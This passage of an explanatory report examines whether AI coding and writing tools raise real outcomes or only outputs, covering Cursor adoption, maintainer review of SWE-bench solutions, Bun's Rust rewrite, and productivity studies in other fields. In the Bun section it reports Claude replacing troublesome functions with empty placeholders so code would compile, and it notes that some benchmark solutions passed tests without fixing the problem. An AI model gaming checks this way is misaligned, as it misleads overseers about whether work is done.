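### Projects that adopted Cursor

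He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed whole projects for longer. They identified 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, dating each adoption by the project's first Cursor configuration file, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They compared how the two groups changed from month to month between January 2024 and August 2025. This difference-in-differences method removes lasting differences between projects and any trend that affects them all.

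They scored each project's code with SonarQube, a program that issues warnings about code that looks unreliable, insecure or hard to maintain. It also calculates "cognitive complexity", a score that rises as more branches, loops and nesting make code harder to follow.

| Monthly measure | Average change after adoption | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | 4.4 |
| Lines added | +28.6% | 13.7 |
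| Warnings | +30.3% | 6.7 |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | 4.8 |
| Complexity | +41.6% | 7.6 |

The changes in commits and duplicated lines could be zero. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months, so the average increase doesn't show how brief it was. Warnings and complexity stayed higher. The researchers give the rise in complexity as 25% in their discussion but 41.6% in their main results.

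Much of this rise comes from the projects having more code. A project with 30% more code and 30% more warnings has no more warnings per line, although somebody still has to deal with the extra ones. When He and colleagues held project size constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. Complexity was still about 9% higher, which is the better estimate of how much harder the Cursor projects' code was to follow than the same amount of other code.

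He and colleagues also estimated how the state of the code in one month affects the pace of work in the next. By their coefficients, doubling a project's complexity reduces new lines by about 39% (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.608). They report a 64.5% fall, but that is the increase in new lines needed to reverse the 39% fall (1 / 0.608 ≈ 1.645). The 41.6% rise in complexity that they measured would reduce new lines by about 22%. In the same model, adopting Cursor nearly triples the number of new lines, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain.

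Messier code is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the burst ended. The researchers suspect that many developers tried Cursor, grew frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, the projects kept up a faster pace.

Another possibility is that Cursor caused only part of the burst, because people may adopt a tool just before a big job, as Docker's adopters seem to have done. The researchers matched projects on their past activity, but past activity doesn't show what a project plans to do next month. To check whether projects had gone quiet after adoption, they kept only the months with at least ten commits, and the effects were weaker but still there.

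These are also volunteer projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its models were much weaker than today's. He and colleagues also acknowledge that complexity scores were designed with human readers in mind. If agents make most of the later changes, code that is hard for people to read may be less of a problem than it used to be, but nobody has shown this. A project's users don't see the warnings or the complexity, and notice only when a fix takes longer to arrive or breaks something else.

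Surveys of professional teams also linked AI use to less reliable software. DORA's 2024 survey associated a 25% rise in AI adoption with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, which reflects how often releases fail or need rework. In the 2025 survey, teams that used more AI had higher throughput but still had less stable delivery. Respondents were describing their own teams, and pressure to ship may lead a team both to use more AI and to break things more often, so the surveys can't show how much of the instability AI caused.

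### Passing tests and passing review

Most coding benchmarks judge AI-written code by running it against tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real bugs and requests from open-source projects, and a model counts as solving one if its code passes the project's tests. But a test checks only what its author thought of. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, also care whether the code is clear, fits the rest of the program and doesn't break other features.

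In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and didn't know which changes came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR reported each model's results as a percentage of that baseline. A model scored 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its solutions.

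With this adjustment, the models' success rate averaged 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when measured by the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. If a model with a benchmark score of 60% attempted a project's 100 open issues, the maintainers would want perhaps 30 of its solutions as they stand.

The maintainers rejected solutions for several reasons. Some passed the tests without fixing the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The failures became less serious over time. Maintainers accepted few more solutions from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the newer model wrote working code of poor quality for many issues that the older one had failed outright. METR also found signs that acceptance was improving more slowly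 than test scores, but this result disappears if only the best model of each period is counted.

The models had one attempt each, while a human contributor normally revises a change after a reviewer objects. METR thinks better instructions or a round of feedback might fix many of the problems, so it does not present the result as a limit on what the models can do. He and colleagues cite a study of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, 83.8% of which the projects accepted. A developer had already looked over those changes and chosen to submit them, often after asking for corrections. The two figures are compatible because METR's covers unrevised model output, while the higher one covers code that a person has spent time on, and any calculation of productivity should include that time.

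Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI found that the tests attached to a real change can be too strict for grading, because they were written to check that one change. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and would have accepted a solution to only one of those issues.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that judges whether code is good enough to merge, not only whether it passes tests. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing down what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that fails any requirement marked as a "blocker" scores zero. Other requirements, such as readability, add to the score but aren't essential. The graders also run the model's own tests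 on the old, faulty code, because tests that pass there don't check the fix.

One task shows how code can behave correctly and still fail. The maintainer of a C++ project wanted every warning to go through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to the screen's error channel. Users would see the same message either way. But if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. Tests of the program's current behaviour couldn't catch this, because that behaviour is correct.

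The newer version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has bigger tasks and 43% more blockers. Some blockers check thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a fault in one place also fixes it in a neighbouring routine that the request didn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on this one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

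The share of the model's solutions that clear every blocker, and that maintainers might therefore merge, must be at least as high as its 49.1% score, because a passing solution can still lose points for style. If passing solutions earned 80% of the points on average, about 61% would have passed (0.491 / 0.8). The tasks are deliberately hard and the instructions deliberately brief, so the model should do better on everyday requests. Cognition has a commercial interest in the remaining gap, though METR, which sells no coding tools, found a similar one with earlier models.

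A maintainer's approval is itself a proxy. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's final reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, and one audit of merged code found a security hole. Maintainers also judge whether a change is well made, which is different from whether anybody needed it.

### When the goal is fixed in advance

Some jobs have a goal that everyone already agrees on and a reliable way to check it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Its 535,496 lines were in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and as a result the team kept finding crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026, Sumner, Bun's creator, used Claude to translate the whole program into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them.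 The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in tokens.

Sumner's new version of Bun had to do what the old one did, and Bun already had a test suite that could check this, with more than a million individual checks on some systems. The team had written the tests in TypeScript, so they worked whichever language Bun itself was written in. Sumner skipped and deleted none of them. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and for each copy that wrote code, at least two others checked that code for faults.

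Even here, the amount of code was a poor measure of progress. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated all the lines within about two days, but the program did not yet compile, and the rest of the time went into making it work. Intermediate targets also misled the agents. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. In response, he told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject workarounds that needed a long justification.

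Only the full test suite was close to the real goal, and the results after it passed were good. Bun 1.4 fixes 128 bugs that the old version still has. In one test that builds a project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Some of the improvement comes from work the team did after the translation. Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, has shipped the new version inside Claude Code since June. Start-up on Linux became 10% faster. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust files in the Claude Code program, which confirms that users are running the new version.

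The tests still missed some faults that the translation introduced. The team knows of 19 and has fixed them all. Several came from code that looks alike in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, one instruction ran in the debugging version but was left out of the version that customers get, which broke part of Bun's web development server. Another mistake cut the number of file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

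Sumner estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, but says the team would never have done it that way. It would have kept fixing memory faults one at a time. The gain is therefore the difference between the new Bun and a slowly improving old one, which is probably large but is not three engineer-years. People are also more likely to write up a successful rewrite than an abandoned one, so Bun is evidence that such projects can succeed, but not of how often they do.

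The case depends on conditions that most programming jobs lack. People already wanted the program, so there was no risk of building something useless, and years of earlier work had produced the tests. The accounting team could move its software to another language in the same way if its tests were as good. But it would have no test suite for finding out which new report would save shopkeepers an afternoon, and agents could write ten working reports without bringing it closer to an answer.

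## Does the same gap appear in other kinds of work?

The gap between outputs and outcomes appears in other kinds of work too, but its size varies widely. Customer support agents with an AI assistant solved more problems per hour, and their customers were about as satisfied as before. Kenyan business owners with an AI adviser received many suggestions, but their businesses did no better on average. On Amazon, the monthly number of new e-books tripled in three years, while the benefit to readers rose by about 7%.

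### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat to users of business software. An AI assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the study could compare those who had it with those who were still waiting. Problems resolved per hour rose 15% on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

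A resolved problem is close to an outcome for the customer, and some AI services already charge for each one. But in the company's records, a customer who gave up may look much like one who got help. The researchers also checked how likely customers were to recommend the company and found no significant change. Customers asked to speak to a manager less often, which suggests that agents weren't handling more chats by dismissing people without helping them.

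When customer support agents answer faster, the number of people who need help doesn't grow. The gain must reach customers as shorter waits or the company as a smaller wage bill, and the count of resolved problems doesn't show which.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt the way top performers work, which may be one reason the best agents gain less.

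### Breast screening

In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast scans read in one of two ways. Two radiologists read each scan in the standard group. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, one radiologist read most of the scans, and two read the riskiest. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*

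Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms. The percentages are shares of all cancers that doctors diagnosed at the screening or before the next one was due. With AI, radiologists found 338 cancers at the screening and 82 more were diagnosed later. Without it, the figures were 262 and 93.

Detecting a cancer is an output of screening. The outcome is that a woman lives longer or needs gentler treatment, which takes many years to measure. Cancers that appear between screenings are an earlier sign of the outcome, because they are often fast-growing and screening did not catch them in time. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was only 11 cases. The 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the true effect could be zero.

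The two groups were almost the same size, so the raw numbers can be compared. AI support led to 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Only longer follow-up can show how many of the 65 belong to each group.

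Researchers needed a large trial even to establish how many cancers were detected. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim results for the trial's first 80,033 participants. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The case for higher productivity is stronger on the input side, because AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% in the interim analysis. The main results indicate that women in the AI group did no worse. If so, the programme achieved at least the same outcome with much less of the radiologists' time.

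### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI on work with a much wider range of possible decisions. They recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food joints, and randomly gave half of them an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Owners wrote to it on WhatsApp, and it answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received business guides for small firms as a placebo, because earlier research had found that people seldom use such guides. Only one owner mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business.

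The average owner with the AI adviser received nearly two dozen suggestions. The researchers measured the result with an index of revenue and profit compiled from four surveys over the next two months. The average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so the researchers did not detect a gain.

The average combined two groups of owners whose results differed, a difference the researchers had planned in advance to look for. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it. Owners who had been doing well "may have benefited by over 15%". The researchers are more confident of the gap between the two groups than of the gain for the stronger one.

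Counting suggestions or questions answered would have missed this, because both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the owners differed in which suggestions they followed. Weaker owners tended to choose generic ones, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising, which raised their costs or lowered their margins without bringing in enough new business. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their businesses. For example, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

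Two months may be too short for advertising to pay off, and the owners reported their own sales and profits. Both could affect the size of the loss. But the control group reported results the same way, so misreporting would explain the split only if the adviser changed how owners reported.

AI helped the weakest workers most in the support study but harmed the weakest business owners in Kenya. A support agent can send the assistant's suggestion almost unchanged, and the customer soon replies if it doesn't work. A business owner has to decide which of two dozen suggestions suits their shop and town, which takes judgement that a struggling owner may lack.

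### Email and meetings

Researchers can see how long people spend on most office work, but not what it achieves. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, in a six-month randomised experiment at 66 large firms. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* that regular users spent a few hours less on email each week, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly.

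Hours spent on email are an input and the emails are the output, but the researchers write that they "do not observe the content of any work". Staff may have sent equally good replies in less time, or shorter and vaguer ones that forced colleagues to write back. It is also unclear what staff did with the hours they saved. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the random assignment makes the time savings themselves credible.

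A manager can't tell from meeting hours alone whether an AI assistant is helping. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper by the Microsoft team, hypothesises that an assistant that transcribes and summarises meetings can make them more effective. If so, staff might reasonably hold fewer meetings, since each one achieves more, or move more of their work into meetings.

### Which kinds of work keep the two together

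Customers who contact support have a specific problem and are still in the chat when the agent suggests an answer, so they can say right away if it doesn't work. A Kenyan business owner's goal of higher profit is just as clear, but a price cut may take weeks to show its effect. By then a rival or a power outage may also have changed sales, so the owner can't quickly tell whether the advice was bad. An email often has no clear goal, and the recipient seldom says whether it was useful.

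Past research can make up for slow feedback. It may take decades to learn whether breast cancer screening saved a woman's life, but long-term trials have already linked earlier detection to fewer deaths from the disease, so doctors take a higher detection rate seriously now. As with any proxy, the link also has to hold for AI-assisted screening, and it would weaken if the extra tumours that AI helps to find were more often harmless.

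It also matters who decides how many items there are. Support agents respond to customers who have problems, and radiologists read the scans of women whom the programme has invited, so the number of items in both jobs roughly matches the number of people who need something. Programmers, by contrast, can open as many pull requests as they like, and writers can publish books that nobody has asked for. When people choose how many items they make, easier production can multiply the number without any change in what other people need.

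### Three times as many books

Amazon's e-book store is the clearest example. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, estimated from the store's search results that new English-language e-books rose from about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 to more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. New travel books rose ninefold. The researchers ran text from a random sample of about 48,000 titles through an AI detector, which found almost no AI text in books from before 2023 but some in more than 60% of new books during 2025.

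Books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than other books of the same category and month, and their average score was lower, at 4.22 stars against 4.46. The researchers used the number of ratings as their main measure of how widely a book was read, after checking that it tracks sales, and adjusted it so that recent books could be compared with older ones.

Readers don't necessarily lose when the average book gets worse, because they can skip the bad ones. Suppose that 1,000 books come out each month and next year 2,000 do. If the new books are as good as the old, the 100th-best book will be better than last year's, because it is drawn from twice as many. If the new books are worse, whether the 100th-best improves depends on how much worse they are. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the 200 most-used books in each category and month were no better than before, while books further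 down the ranking had improved. Someone looking for a guide to an obscure town may therefore have gained, though people who read only the most popular titles have not.

To put a figure on the benefit, they used a standard model of how people choose among products and calculated consumer surplus, the benefit to buyers beyond what they pay. They compared the books that readers could choose from in each year with the same list minus the AI books. The gain can be written approximately as

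gain = (1 / (1 − a))^(1 − σ) − 1

Here, a is the AI books' share of the total use of the year's new books, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely books replace one another. If σ is high, someone who picks up an AI book would have been almost as happy with another book. The researchers took σ = 0.443 from their earlier work on Amazon. The last column of the table shows the share of use that their results imply under this formula.

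| Year | New books with AI text, by the detector | Gain in benefit to readers | Implied share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | rose to 30% | 0.44% | about 1% |
| 2024 | rose to 45% | 3.26% | about 6% |
| 2025 | rose above 60% | 7.23% | about 12% |

In 2025, AI books made up more than half of new titles but got about an eighth of the use. The gain for 2025 would be 9.8% with σ at 0.25 and 3.2% with σ at 0.75. In a revised version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel call the gain modest and leave the 7% figure out of their summary.

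In the model, adding a book to the list never reduces the benefit, because the model ignores the effort of searching. The 7% therefore leaves out the money a reader loses on a bad guidebook and the ten minutes a reader spends sorting real biographies from generated ones. The true gain is probably smaller, though the researchers note that AI books tend to be cheaper and that star ratings may help readers avoid the worst.

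The tripling is also open to question. According to FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026), Amazon said its internal figures didn't show that much growth, but it wouldn't share them. Copyright registrations and ISBNs don't show a similar surge either, which Reimers and Waldfogel take to mean that the growth is largely in self-published e-books.

Most of the gap between AI books and others exists because new authors, and authors whose earlier books had sold poorly, were more likely to use AI. Among books by the same author, the AI ones still did worse, but the gap was only a little over a third as large, and it shrank between 2023 and 2025. Authors who were already writing before 2023 published more books than before, so the newcomers don't seem to have driven them out.

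The remaining gap might exist partly because AI changes how long people keep working on a task. In an experiment with professional illustrators, *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) found that AI gave them a quick start but made further effort much less rewarding. Many stopped early and accepted a worse picture, though they produced more pictures per hour.

New companies have followed a similar pattern to books. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that AI led more people to start ventures, especially on their own, but the number of high-quality ventures did not rise proportionally.

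### When effort stops being a signal

A book that nobody reads takes up little of other people's time, but somebody has to read a job application or a scientific paper to decide what to do with it. Readers used to save time by judging how much effort had gone into it, and AI has made that much harder.

Suppose the accounting company advertises for a programmer and 50 people apply, of whom 10 would do the job well. A strong applicant, who knows this kind of software, can write a letter about the company's product in half an hour, while a weak one would need most of a day and decides it isn't worth it. The company receives 10 tailored letters and 40 generic ones, interviews the 10 applicants who wrote tailored letters for half an hour each, and hires one.

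Now any applicant can produce a tailored letter with AI in two minutes, and all 50 do. The company can interview 10 at random, of whom on average only two will be strong, or it can interview everyone. If it interviews everyone, the hours look like this:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored letters | 10 | 50 |
| Applicants' time writing them | 5 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Company's time interviewing | 5 hours | 25 hours |
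| Total | 10 hours | 26 hours 40 minutes |

Job applicants now write 30 tailored letters an hour instead of two, but filling a job takes more than two and a half times as long as before, and employers do the extra work.

Economists call an application letter written without AI a costly signal. It was informative about ability only because a good letter took weak applicants more effort than strong ones. A task that took everyone an hour would have shown who was keen, but not who was able. AI removes the information about ability by making a good letter almost equally easy for everyone, even if all the letters improve.

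In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs. They measured how closely each application for a coding job was tailored to the advertisement. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with tailored applications before AI writing tools became available, but not afterwards. Using a model of the market, Galdin and Silbert estimated that if applications no longer carried any information about ability, the ablest fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Actual hiring may have changed less, because the simulation assumes that applications lose all of this information.

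*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) covers the same website after it introduced its own AI tool for writing cover letters. Applicants with access to the tool heard back from employers more often, but much of their gain probably came at the expense of other applicants, because an employer with one job to fill still hires one person. The link between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 51% once the tool was available. Employers relied more on applicants' past work, which is harder to fake but doesn't help people looking for their first job.

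### Who reads the extra papers

Scientific papers show a similar change. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Scientists who started using AI to write produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. The researchers inferred AI use from the text, so they may have missed scientists who thoroughly edited what the AI wrote. Scientists may also start using AI when they have a lot to write up, which would exaggerate its effect.

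The same study used 28,000 peer review reports and other data to examine quality. In papers written without AI, more complex prose tended to go with better work, so a busy editor could use it as a rough guide. In papers written with AI, complex prose was more often a sign of weak research. Singh (2025), of the research institute Data & Society, describes the same problem at arXiv, the largest preprint site, where a polished paper no longer shows that there is scholarship behind it.

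ArXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Volunteers check submissions before they appear. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. Boboris, writing for the site, explains that moderators used to have a rough idea of a normal submission rate because authors could write only so many papers, and that AI has removed this practical limit.

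The extra papers therefore sometimes burden people other than those who write them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the site's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors send in many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait for days or weeks. An author who uses AI to write four thin papers instead of one quadruples their output but can also delay other people's research.

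In October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Avasthi (2026), a biologist, objects that the amount of science on record now depends on how many hours volunteers can spare instead of how much science people do. The limit applies even to someone who uses AI and automated equipment and may get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers count towards it.

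The objection is fair in the case of prolific researchers with good results, who face the same limit as people who flood the site. But moderators' limited hours already constrained the site before October, and the resulting delays affected every author. Under a limit, an author with five papers and two places has to choose which two to send, and readers can again learn something from that choice, as they once could from the hours spent on a letter. The limit can't cap total submissions, because it applies to each author and doesn't restrict the number of authors.

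## What does a large rise in code say about progress at an AI company?

A large rise in code suggests that a company's researchers are getting more done, but it is only a rough guide to how much more, and a rougher one to how fast the company's AI is improving. Anthropic is the best case to examine because there are estimates of its code, its research output and how fast its models are improving. Its engineers merged about 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents, and over 45 times as much in the third. By one calculation, 8 times the code means about 2.8 times the research output. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

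### Two counts of code

The 8x figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how far AI is speeding up the company's own work. Lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. The account gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Because the count was flat until 2025, a baseline of 2024 alone gives nearly the same multiple as one of 2021–2024, but including 2025 would raise the baseline and make the multiple smaller.

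The 8x is an average, calculated by dividing the total code by the number of people who had contributed any in the previous twelve months. Anthropic describes it as the gain of the typical engineer, but a few people running many agents could account for much of it.

The higher figure is in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. It compares daily code per engineer in the third quarter with 2024. If the two figures measure the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, after growing only from 5.8 to 8 times the baseline in the previous quarter. Engineers may have handed far more work to agents that summer, or the filing may count code or engineers differently.

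Anthropic called the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad the count.

### From code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked in July 2026 what 8 times the code implies about a researcher's total output. He used a form of value uplift in which 2x means that AI helps researchers as much as if they did everything, including reading and meetings, at twice the speed. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI and half on other work, such as designing experiments, and that AI speeds up only the coding. If the value of their work is the square root of the product of code and other work, 8 times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8 ≈ 2.83 times the value.

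The square root assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and everything else. Kwa's general version has two equations:

U = [s × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − s)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Here U is the factor by which research output grows, M the factor by which code grows, s the share of time that coding took before AI, g the speedup per hour of coding, and σ the elasticity. The first equation is Cunningham's formula for the gain from faster tasks. The second gives the amount of code people write once they move their time to where it is worth most. Anthropic has published M but not g, so Kwa chose a value for σ, found the g that makes M equal 8, and calculated U.

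The rise in output barely changes with σ, because a lower σ makes extra code less useful but implies a larger speedup in coding. If σ is 0.5, extra code is of limited use without more of everything else, so researchers cut their coding from 50% of their time to 17%. To write eight times the code in that time, they must produce 23 times as much per hour. The extra code and the time freed for other work together raise output to 2.75x. If σ is 2, code substitutes well for other work, so researchers spend 83% of their time on it. A speedup of 4.8x then explains the extra code, and output rises to 2.91x.

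If researchers divide their time sensibly, the 8x rise in code also rules out the strictest form of the bottleneck argument, in which code cannot substitute for any other work. In that case they would never write more than twice as much code, because they would have no use for more.

### Why 2.8x may be too high

Kwa gives three plausible reasons why the true gain could be below 2x. One is that AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls this estimate "sketchy", but dividing by it reduces the rise in code from 8 times to 4.4 times. In a version of Kwa's model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than critical code, the same correction lowers the gain in research output from 2.33–2.66x to 1.84–2.08x.

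Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the 8x. Code per person was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI wrote the majority of it, so a switch from human to AI code can't account for much of the later growth. But researchers who no longer have time to read the code can't trim it, so wordiness may grow with volume. Later figures give some reason to suspect this. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of an Anthropic study, reports that commits per engineer have risen 5.1-fold since December 2025. Code per engineer rose about 18-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 (45 / 2.5), so the average commit would now hold about three and a half times as much code. Those commits may contain bigger pieces of work, or longer code for the same work.

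Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a map of a project's tasks and a complete rebuild of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa does set a minimum value for such code. If AI speeds up writing it less than 25-fold and people still choose to spend time on it, code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of core coding.

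The third reason is enjoyment. The model assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research. If they find directing agents more fun than designing experiments, they will write more code than research needs, and under that assumption, the extra code will count as evidence of its value.

Kwa still thinks the gain is probably above 2x, with 2.5x as a central estimate, partly because the model counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the model's 2.83x would become 3.22x. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, gives the objections more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Rush estimates that the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x. In the simplest version of the model, that gives only about 1.6 times the output.

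### The same equations at 45 times the code

Kwa published no results for 45x. The last three columns of the table come from a new calculation with Kwa's equations, which again assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI.

| Elasticity | Output at 8x code | Coding speedup implied | Time spent coding | Output at 45x code | Coding speedup implied | Time spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
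| 0.5 | 2.75x | 23x | 17% | 3.7x | 550x | 4% |
| 1 | 2.83x | 8x | 50% | 6.7x | 45x | 50% |
| 2 | 2.91x | 4.8x | 83% | 12.2x | 23x | 96% |

At 8x the three estimates of output are within 6% of one another, and at 45x the highest is more than three times the lowest. The agreement at 8x was a coincidence. Near an elasticity of 1, raising σ by one unit changes the logarithm of U by about

s × (1 − s) × [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M]

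which is zero when M is about 7.4. At 8 it is 0.02, so raising the elasticity from 1 to 1.1 changes output by about 0.2%. At 45 it is 0.86, and the same step changes output by about 9%.

Both ends of the 45x range look unlikely, since one requires a 550-fold speedup and the other leaves researchers almost no time for anything but code. If coding now takes between 20% and 80% of their time, the equations give between 5.0x and 9.1x. Correcting for wordiness lowers all the estimates. If the same job now takes 1.83 times as many lines, the three estimates in the table fall to 3.5x, 5.0x and 7.1x. When σ is 0.5, even unlimited code can't raise output beyond 4x, so we would learn almost nothing new from a further doubling of code.

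### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic's study of its workforce gives some evidence on which elasticity is right. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Code per person, sales per sales representative and the number of contracts that staff processed all rose. The researchers followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

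A closed sale is closer to an outcome than a merged line of code, though sales also rise when customers want the product more. According to the Korean summary, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and found that Anthropic's engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code. The engineers chose when to adopt agents, so keener or busier ones may have done so first.

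Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents can produce. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. About 80% of the time in interactive sessions is spent waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. "Meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of agents, now makes up 22% of employees' work, up from 10%.

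These findings suggest that code and human judgement are complements at Anthropic, as the stage-by-stage model of software production would predict, so they support the lower half of the 45x estimates. They are not conclusive, though. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little compared with an idle engineer, who still draws a salary, so the company might lose nothing important if its agents spent most of their time waiting.

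### How fast the models are improving

When an AI company writes much more code, the next question is whether better models arrive sooner. A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free tokens.

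The team's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

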